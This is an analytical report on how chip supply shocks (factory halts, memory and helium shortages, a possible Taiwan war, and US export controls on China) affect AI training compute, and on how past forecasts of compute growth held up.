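The result for the halt generously assumes that factories return to their old path, which requires restarting at about 1.6 times the output they had when they stopped. They can do that only if companies keep installing machines and packaging lines while production is down. If output instead restarts at its old level and grows from there, the stock stays at 63% of trend and the six-month delay is permanent.

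Chip retirements change the numbers less than one might expect. If 30% of chips wore out each year, as *GATE* assumes, the stock would fall to 54% of trend by the end of the halt but return to 93% after two years. Some of the chips that factories failed to make would have worn out by then anyway. Owners would probably run old chips for longer during a shortage.

Laboratories would also have some warning, because a finished wafer takes two to three months to become a chip ready for sale, and owners then have to install it. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year that it took only weeks. A halt in wafer production could therefore take three to six months to affect data centres, unless half-finished chips were also trapped in Taiwan.

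### Protecting one large run

A laboratory doesn't have to shrink all its work equally. Suppose its compute normally grows as fast as the world's stock, and its largest run uses 5% of that compute when the shock begins. OpenAI's spending figures for 2024 and 2025 imply roughly that share. If the run has to grow 5× a year, its planned share of the laboratory's chips doubles every year:

| Time since the shock began | Planned share | Share after a six-month halt | Share after a flat year |
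|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 years | 20% | 22% | 37% |
| 3 years | 40% | 42% | 87% |

For a year, the laboratory could protect the run fairly easily. It has 77 of every 100 chips it had planned for. Suppose it had meant to use 10 for the run, 40 for other research and 50 for serving users. It could maintain the run and user service as planned by cutting other research from 40 chips to 17. If it protected research instead, service would fall from 50 chips to 27. Spreading the loss over both would cut each by about a quarter. Running fewer experiments would slow progress in algorithms, while cutting service would reduce revenue.

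This protection runs out after a flat year. By the third year, the run would take 87% of the laboratory's chips, leaving only 13% for customers and experiments. The laboratory would have to train a smaller model, train for longer or outbid other companies for chips.

### Earthquakes, memory and single suppliers

Most earthquakes delay chip production briefly without slowing its long-term growth. TSMC had most of its production running again within days of the strong earthquakes of April 2024 and January 2025. Even if all AI chip production stopped for two weeks, the stock of AI chips would be only 1.4% below trend a year later, a delay of less than a week. An earthquake that wrecked lithography machines would be much worse, because TSMC would have to replace them with machines it had meant to use for expansion.

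The damage also depends on who else uses the scarce part. If AI chip designers can outbid phone or PC makers for it, AI chip output may hardly fall. Outbidding others would help little with high-bandwidth memory, because AI chips already use nearly all of it. Two of its three makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean and produce most of it at home. If half the world's supply disappeared for six months, AI chip output halved with it, and output then returned fully to its old path, the stock of AI chips would be 12% below trend a year after the shock began. That is a delay of about 1.6 months, and it would shrink to under a month after two years.

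ASML is the only company that makes EUV lithography machines, so growth in chip output depends on its deliveries. SK Hynix placed a record $7.9 billion order for the machines in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. If ASML delivered none for a year, factories could keep using the machines they have, as long as they got spare parts, but they would have trouble expanding. The slowdown would start later than the missed deliveries, since factories need time to install machines. Suppose that, for one year, AI chip output grew only because designs improved, by about 1.35×, and then resumed its old growth rate. Output would then stay at 54% of what it would otherwise have been, a permanent delay of about eight months.

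Substrates are another weak point. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all the insulating film in the substrates of advanced chips. Factories use up film continuously, so production would stop once stocks ran out, but it could restart soon after deliveries resumed. PC and server processors need the same film, so AI chip designers could probably win a large part of whatever was left.

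### The helium shock of 2026

The war in Iran tested how the chip industry responds to losing a material, in this case helium. Iranian strikes hit Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex around the start of March 2026. QatarEnergy, the state company that runs the complex, stopped production and declared force majeure, which released it from its delivery contracts. Qatar had produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to US Geological Survey figures that Tom's Hardware cites.

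Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive gases, and for many of these jobs they have no practical substitute. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea got almost 65% of its helium from Qatar, according to *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply* (Jacobs).

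Suppliers soon began rationing helium. Airgas, an American gas company, told one customer to expect at most half its normal monthly supply and to pay a surcharge, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. Spot prices for helium more than doubled.

The lasting loss of helium from the damage to Qatar's plant is much smaller than the initial loss. Qatar said the strikes had cut its annual helium exports by 14% and that repairs could take up to five years. That cut equals about 5% of world supply. Most of the shortage came from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships virtually all its helium. The shortage was still severe eight months later, when Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) put the loss since the war began at about 30% of world supply.

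Even so, the shortage doesn't seem to have stopped AI chip production from growing. SK Hynix said early on that it had enough in stock, and TSMC expected no significant short-term effect. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The total computing capacity of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled in the third quarter, and factories would have made many of the wafers for those chips after the strikes.

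Output might have grown faster with plenty of helium, and one supplier's shipments can't rule that out. But the outcome fits the idea that a helium shortage cuts other uses before it cuts AI chip production. Helium costs little compared with the chips it helps to make, so chipmakers can outbid most other buyers.

### A blockade or war over Taiwan

No other supplier could make up for the loss of Taiwan, because virtually all leading AI chips are made there, according to the national-security publication Lawfare. TSMC's Arizona factories would still supply wafers, but those wafers also need CoWoS packaging.

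A blockade could leave the factories intact, but they would still have to stop if they ran out of fuel, gases or chemicals, since Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. If the blockade ended within months and companies had kept building factories elsewhere, the result might look like the six-month halt. A war would probably destroy factories and scatter the engineers who know how to run them, so the industry would grow more slowly afterward in addition to losing months of production.

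Recovery outside Taiwan would be slow, even though Samsung and Intel can make advanced chips and Samsung has made some of Nvidia's earlier graphics processors. Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to another company's process, order new masks (the patterns that lithography machines print) and wait for the failure rate to come down. It would also have to compete with Apple and TSMC's other customers for the same production lines.

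The time needed to recover is highly uncertain, and estimates differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on an online forum, cites a report estimating that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion that predicts world microprocessor production would be at "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". Neither figure is an estimate of AI chip output.

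Suppose, for example, that nobody makes leading AI chips for 20 months, after which other factories start at TSMC's pre-war output and grow 2.5× a year. The stock of chips would fall to 22% of trend and stay there, a permanent delay of 20 months. To get back to trend, the new factories would have to start at 4.6 times TSMC's pre-war output, which seems very unlikely. If they started at a tenth of TSMC's pre-war output, the delay would eventually grow to more than four years.

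The largest run might stay on trend for part of that time. If it used 1% of the world's chips when the war began and kept growing 5× a year, it would need 15% of a fixed stock after 20 months. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's chips for all its work at the end of 2025. If the run started at 4%, it would need 58% after 20 months, and growth would have to stop well before then.

Money would be scarcer too. Bloomberg Economics, cited in MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), estimates that a blockade would cost the world economy $5 trillion and a war $10 trillion, or about 5% and 10% of world output. A newer estimate in Insurance Journal (2026) is that first-year output would fall 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea, which makes most high-bandwidth memory. Baker Institute (2024) concludes that chip disruption would be far worse than in the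 pandemic shortage, when most factories were still working.

### How likely is a war, and what would it do to AI dates?

The available probabilities come mostly from forecasting sites. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 35% in 2026. Manifold users bet play money, and the question requires at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel to be on Taiwan to take control of the main island, so a blockade alone wouldn't count. One trader there quotes a 43% estimate from the forecasting group Sentinel, with individual forecasts ranging from 20% to 70%. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites Manifold odds of 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, and says the 22% may be a bit high.

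A 35% chance of a 20-month delay is an average delay of seven months, but forecasters shouldn't simply add seven months to their forecasts, because the actual delay would be either zero or much longer. A forecaster who takes the risk seriously should mainly move some probability from the early 2030s to later years, and the median might move only a little. The risk matters more for longer timelines, because an invasion in 2029 can't delay a milestone that laboratories reach in 2028.

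Very few published forecasts of AI dates account for a Taiwan war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) probably come closest in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and multiply the probabilities of ten steps towards it. One step is avoiding a war that derails progress, and they give that a 70% chance. They expect an invasion of Taiwan to delay AGI by years, partly because sanctions could shut down most AI chip production even without a wider war.

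Their conclusion hardly depends on Taiwan. They estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, and removing the risk of war would raise it only to about 0.6%. The 70% covers all wars, not just one over Taiwan, and is conditional on AGI being within reach, which they think would make war more likely because rivals would fear losing their military and economic standing.

Two other forecasts come from very small betting markets. One, Manifold's *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, puts the chance at 18%, based on 15 traders. It would measure the change using another site's AGI forecast. It pays out only if a war happens, so traders have little reason to research it.

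In Manifold's *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030*, the median forecast is that a dollar would buy between 2 and 4 times as much computing ten years after an invasion as before it. Traders put a 29% chance on more than 8 times as much and a 19% chance on less than before the invasion. Growth of 1.35× a year would give about 20 times as much over the same decade, so the median implies a severe slowdown. The market has only five traders, so it is close to a poll of their opinions.

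*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* reworks the AI 2027 scenario to explore when its fictional companies would build the same systems after an invasion. It works within that one scenario and doesn't forecast probabilities. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says the AI Futures Project's own adjusted forecasts don't mention a conflict over Taiwan. It considers leaving such events out of a model reasonable, but wants forecasters to disclose the omission and estimate the probability of those events separately.

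### Why governments might spend more

A war could also make AI a military priority. Governments that had treated it as a commercial technology might start paying for autonomous weapons or intelligence analysis. They would also have a strong reason to finance chip factories at home, whatever the cost. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers "secret Manhattan Projects" to build AGI possible if American or Chinese leaders came to see AGI as important during a conflict.

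Such spending could add few chips in the first few years, because new factories take too long to build. Governments could do more with existing chips. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the same shares apply to the 20 million H100e in the world in May 2026, the United States has about 14 million, roughly eight times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

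If the American government could use all those chips in one training run for 100 days, at 40% of peak speed, the run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is around 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, or nearly three years of growth at 5× a year. No government could realistically do this, since the chips belong to many companies and sit in many data centres. But a government that took a tenth of them could train a model with ten times Grok 4's compute, without any new chips from Taiwan.

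This is the strongest argument for expecting a war to speed up frontier training, at least for a year or two. The gain would happen only once and would take chips away from experiments, businesses and ordinary users. Governments at war might also attack each other's chip factories and data centres. If an attack destroyed a fifth of the world's chips while factories kept to their planned output, the stock would initially be about three months behind schedule. If Taiwan's factories were also closed, replacing the destroyed chips could take years.

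## What happened to Chinese training compute when chip exports were restricted?

Chinese developers kept training larger models after the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, but they fell further behind in compute. From late 2021 to January 2025, the training compute of leading Chinese language models grew about 2.9× a year, compared with 4.8× for leading models elsewhere, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed in capability by only about seven months on average.

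The export controls are the closest observed example of a supply shock in AI. They differ from a shock caused by an earthquake or a war because the United States introduced them in stages and Chinese companies found several ways around them.

### The rules since 2022

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of chips that exceeded limits on arithmetic speed and on the bandwidth of their connections to other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with nearly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower connections. The department restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed.

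ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives estimates of how many chips Chinese customers bought legally:

| Chip | Freely sold until | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

China bought 13 times as many H20s as H800s but got only about twice the computing capacity from them. However, the H20 has unusually high memory bandwidth, which makes it good at serving users. The 2023 rules therefore restricted training more than they restricted running finished models.

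In December 2024, the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. In April 2025, it began requiring a licence to sell the H20 chip there. It relaxed that rule in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China, and a rule published in January 2026 set the conditions. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that exports to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers, and that the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States. The US government also charged a 25% tariff. By May, the government had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

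Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. An H200 counts as roughly one H100e, so those chips would increase the computing capacity inside China by about a third. The Chinese government therefore caused some of the country's 2026 chip shortage by choice, partly to help domestic chipmakers.

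### Smuggling and renting

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of a world total of 20 million:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

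A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models would need for training and use, also came to about 2.8 million. Without the rented chips, the total is 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's capacity, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 10%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Known allegations cover about 280,000 H100e, almost 90% of which comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The total depends mainly on how much smuggling has gone undetected, and Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible. Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia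 recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Renting chips abroad was generally legal, and ChinaTalk thinks data centres in Southeast Asia supplied most of the rented capacity. It doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But during training, chips mainly exchange data with others in the same data centre, so the distance to China shouldn't matter much.

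The United States moved to restrict renting on 16 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes limits on chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. If the rule works that way, it will slow the growth of rented capacity but may leave existing capacity available. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* quotes Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, as saying it "sets everyone back in China".

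### Huawei's stockpile

Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks before the December 2024 restrictions took effect. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to China that December.

The stockpile was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Much of this production depended on foreign parts. Analysts who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

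Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026, and Huawei has already had to change its products. Half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory instead of HBM, and Huawei designed them for the first stage of answering a user's request. About 510,000 others use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 use HBM made in China.

The HBM restrictions took more than a year to have much effect on Huawei's output, which nearly doubled in 2026. A forecaster who looked only at finished chips could easily have concluded that the restrictions had failed.

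Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to only 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73× to 11× between 2026 and 2028 as CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands quickly, but Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7× to 9×. Huawei can't easily match those gains because export controls also keep the best lithography machines out of China.

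### How large were Chinese training runs?

In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the training compute that leading developers elsewhere were already using. At 2.9× growth a year, that delay implies a gap of about 8×. Another reasonable fit to the trend gives 3.5× growth a year and a delay of a year and a half, which implies a gap of about 6.5×.

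The controls don't explain all of this. Epoch AI's preferred trend for China changes slope in October 2021, a year before the first chip restrictions. Chinese companies could also buy H800s legally until October 2023, so the data include little more than a year of tight supply. Money probably mattered too. The Next Web (2026) cites a Stanford report that puts American private investment in AI at 23 times China's.

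We can still estimate roughly how large the effect could have been. Suppose Chinese training compute would have grown 4.8× a year from October 2022 if there had been no controls. By January 2025, it would have been larger by a factor of:

(4.8 ÷ 2.9)^2.25 ≈ 3.1

If effective compute at the frontier grows 14× a year, as in the earlier example, a 3.1-fold reduction in compute puts a developer about five months further behind. This estimate is probably too high for the period up to January 2025, because it treats all of the slower growth as an effect of the controls.

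The gap has probably widened since then. If both trends had continued, it would have reached about 20× by late 2026. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. He was comparing total resources, so the gap between individual training runs could differ.

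Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, allows another rough check. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. A commenter on *On Kimi K3*, a detailed review of the model, puts the number in use at 104 billion. If Moonshot trained it on 40 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, the main training run would have taken:

6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

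That is about a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Twice as many tokens would double the result, and the calculation leaves out reinforcement learning.

### Why developers still prefer Nvidia

On paper, China has enough domestic chips for larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e. If all its chips ran at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 11 times the estimated training compute of Kimi K3. But the chips are much less energy-efficient, and the site uses about 2,100 watts per H100e, compared with 630 at xAI's Colossus 2.

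Software is a bigger problem for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. This is the clearest known case in which replacing Nvidia's chips delayed a Chinese model, although the cause was unreliable technology rather than a shortage of chips.

Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* concludes that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. However, Z.ai says it trained an image model entirely on domestic chips, and the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether Meituan's claim is plausible.

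Chinese developers may also have trained leading models on chips that the United States has never allowed Nvidia to export to China. A study reported by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in these models that suggest the developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### A seven-month lag

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This is also roughly how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download them) and the best American models are closed.

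The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar gap on cybersecurity tasks. *On Kimi K3* reports AISI's estimate as four to seven months for open-weight models before Kimi K3, down from six to ten months a year earlier. It notes that most of the tasks were short, which suits open-weight models, and that results on longer tasks are less favourable to them. The estimate is also little evidence about skills other than cybersecurity.

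Some comparisons make the gap look even smaller. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers. Under the standard rating formula, that lead means the American model would win about 56% of votes between the two. Users who ask easy questions may not notice even a large difference in ability.

Kimi K3 beat most earlier Chinese models on many benchmarks, but it didn't break the trend. The review puts it about six months behind, and an unofficial score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the Chinese trend line.

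### How can such a large compute gap cause such a small lag?

A lag of several months is roughly what we should expect when the frontier moves quickly. Suppose a Chinese developer has algorithms as good as anyone's but only an eighth of the training compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows 14× a year, the lag is:

log(8) ÷ log(14) ≈ 0.79 years, or about 9 months

With a twentieth of the compute, the expected lag is about 14 months. The actual lag averages seven months, so Chinese developers must be making up some of the difference in other ways.

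Chinese labs may get more from each FLOP. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s and adapted its methods to the hardware. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as the company's previous model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8 trillion parameter Kimi K3*. But that figure doesn't compare Moonshot with American labs, which have also improved their methods.

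Chinese developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of doing this with millions of exchanges. Although Anthropic competes with them, the review of Kimi K3 also finds signs of distillation, but considers it far from a full explanation of the model's ability. The review cites an estimate that Kimi K3's pre-training was about eight months behind the frontier and that the later stages of training were closer. We would expect this pattern if distillation mainly helped with the later stages.

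Labs that follow others can also skip experiments by copying published methods, so a much smaller total budget doesn't have to mean a proportionally smaller final training run. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

### What if the leaders lost their chips?

Chinese developers stayed close to American companies with less compute partly because those companies kept advancing. If a war over Taiwan cut off the chip supply to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, Chinese developers would have no stronger models to distil and fewer results to copy, so they would have to run experiments that they can now skip.

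By ChinaTalk's figures, about 68% of the compute available to Chinese companies came from foreign chips that they bought, smuggled or rented. They could get these chips because TSMC was still making more every year for everyone else. If TSMC stopped, replacement chips would be hard to find, because smugglers and cloud companies would have few new ones to sell or rent.

A war might also come too suddenly for companies to stockpile memory. The Chinese case suggests that developers behind the leaders can lose access to the best chips and fall only months further behind, but the same loss could delay the leaders for much longer.

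### Did the controls slow China or help it?

The main argument that the controls worked is that China is short of compute. Huawei can't make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia's, and Chinese executives complain about the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. If so, restricting those exports greatly reduces how much Chinese companies can train.

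Critics reply that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient and created a market for domestic chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents DeepSeek's models as examples of this, but agrees that the controls raised costs. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that SemiAnalysis called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" days before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Early assessments put the model level with Claude Opus 4.8 but below the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it didn't refute SemiAnalysis's claim.

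Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials eventually saw H200 sales as a way to slow China's push for chip independence. According to Epoch AI, that push could succeed because Chinese laboratories that have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in them, and Huawei can then improve the software and design better chips.

Both sides are probably partly right, but so far the loss of foreign chips looks larger than the gain from substitutes. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips for training when they can get them. They might have developed some of their more efficient methods even without the controls, since every laboratory wants to save compute.

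Domestic chips could matter more by 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100e that year. That would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

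## Did past forecasts of compute growth hold up when chips were scarce?

Chip shortages don't explain most of the errors in past forecasts of training compute. The 2018 forecasts were too high because developers' spending soon grew more slowly. Forecasts from a 2022 tournament were too low because participants expected spending to stay almost flat. Epoch AI's 2024 projection of 4× growth a year held up until at least July 2025. Growth since then is hard to estimate because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use.

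### Tenfold growth a year

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown roughly tenfold a year since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI saw reasons for the trend to continue for several more years but was very uncertain that it would. Co-founder Greg Brockman sounded more confident when he told a congressional hearing that OpenAI expected five more years of such growth on existing types of hardware.

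In fact, the growth had almost stopped. A forum note, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, estimates that the largest run grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. By 2023, the error was enormous. AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in OpenAI's data, took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in late 2017. Tenfold growth a year from there gives:

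1.6 × 10²³ × 10^5.4 ≈ 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in March 2023

GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2,000 times less.

The early growth in training compute couldn't last, probably because it depended on low starting costs. In 2012, researchers trained the image-recognition system AlexNet on two graphics cards in less than a week, which left room to use thousands of times more compute before cost became a serious problem. By 2018, the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars. Three more years of tenfold annual growth would have raised that to several billion, minus any savings from cheaper chips.

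Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, pointed out this problem two months after OpenAI's analysis. He estimated that the AlphaGo Zero project had cost about $10 million and that, on OpenAI's trend, the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one project, it could follow the trend for:

1.13 × log₁₀($20 billion ÷ $10 million) ≈ 3.7 years

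It could manage about 4.6 years if chips got cheaper quickly. A government willing to spend 1% of GDP, as the United States did on the Manhattan Project, could keep going for five or six years, and much cheaper specialised hardware might extend that to about ten.

Carey was right that the trend would end, but developers never came close to his spending limit. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, a fortieth of what Carey thought a company could afford. He had allowed for this by giving his dates as upper limits and noting that growth could stop earlier if AI research proved less profitable than expected.

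### The shortage warning of 2022

*AI and Compute* (2022), a report by Lohn and Musser for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considered chip supply as well as cost. It calculated what would happen if training compute kept growing at the rate OpenAI had reported. By the end of 2025, the largest run would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years, and by June 2026 it would cost more than US GDP.

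They estimated that 35 million accelerators reached data centres each year. Epoch AI later expected Nvidia to ship about 2 million H100s in 2024, so the estimate was probably more than ten times too high. But the error hardly affects their conclusion. When demand grows tenfold a year, a tenfold error in supply moves the date when demand exceeds supply by only a year. If demand grew fourfold a year, the same error would move it by 20 months.

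Lohn and Musser warned that compute growth would soon slow and suspected that it already had. For example, they estimated that a trillion-parameter model Nvidia had sketched out would have been a year behind the trend if released in October 2021. It would have been almost three years behind if OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling were extended directly from AlphaGo Zero.

During the pandemic chip shortage, graphics cards sold for two or three times their retail price. But the shortage can't have started the slowdown in training runs, which began around 2018. The largest runs also used few chips relative to supply. Nvidia and Microsoft trained their 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model on 4,480 GPUs. Lohn and Musser estimated that even a 100-trillion-parameter model would need only 83,000 GPUs for a year, or 0.2% of the annual supply. If the annual supply was instead 2 million chips, the share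 would still be only about 4%.

The report's broader prediction, that progress would depend much more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, held up less well. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Lohn and Musser's example of a possible GPT-4 was surprisingly close. They calculated that a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million to train. The GPT-4 that OpenAI released the following year used about half that much compute.

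### What forecasters thought developers would spend

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. One question asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The median answer was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

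Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already about $60 million. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and probably trained mostly in 2024, cost much more. Epoch AI uses $200 million for the model's pre-training cost in one illustration and elsewhere suggests a total slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. These figures would make the superforecasters' median 6 to 14 times too low.

The superforecasters' expectations for later years look even worse. Their answers imply that spending would grow 6–11% a year from 2024 to 2050. Even at 11%, spending would take about 25 years to rise from $35 million to the cost of Grok 4, which xAI released about six months after the forecast date.

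Some forecasters expected low spending because they thought manufacturing would limit computing power. Others expected it because training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, because technology companies were cutting budgets, or because they thought developers would run out of text. One team cited Carey's argument that the 2018 trend could last only a few more years. But Carey had shown only that costs couldn't keep rising tenfold a year. They could still rise two- or threefold a year, which is roughly what happened.

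The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants couldn't know how much money would soon flow into AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reviews the first 38 questions to resolve, finds similar underestimates on AI benchmarks. On four of them, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of past trends. For training compute, though, extrapolation worked only with the right trend. Someone who extended OpenAI's tenfold growth from 2018 would have done far worse than the tournament's participants did.

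Users of the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated compute. In the question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used*, their median forecast for one date was equivalent to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The result was about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 19 times as high.

Cotra's forecast, made two years before the tournament, was much closer. She predicted a $1 billion training run in 2025 that would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 cost about half as much as she expected, but each dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. Cotra had not interviewed any hardware experts and, as Hadshar notes, thought her hardware price forecasts were the part of her report most likely to be wrong.

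Cotra expected training compute to less than double each year after 2025, which implies a run of roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. The publicly known runs don't contradict this forecast, but her reason for it looks wrong. She expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025, yet OpenAI planned to triple its compute budget in 2026.

### Epoch AI's fourfold path

Epoch AI's 2024 study of what would be feasible by 2030 took growth of about 4× a year as its baseline. The result for any given date depends on which model the calculation starts from. Meta used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, while GPT-4 took about half as much 16 months earlier:

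| Date | 4× a year from Llama 3.1 | 4× a year from GPT-4 | Largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| July 2026 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
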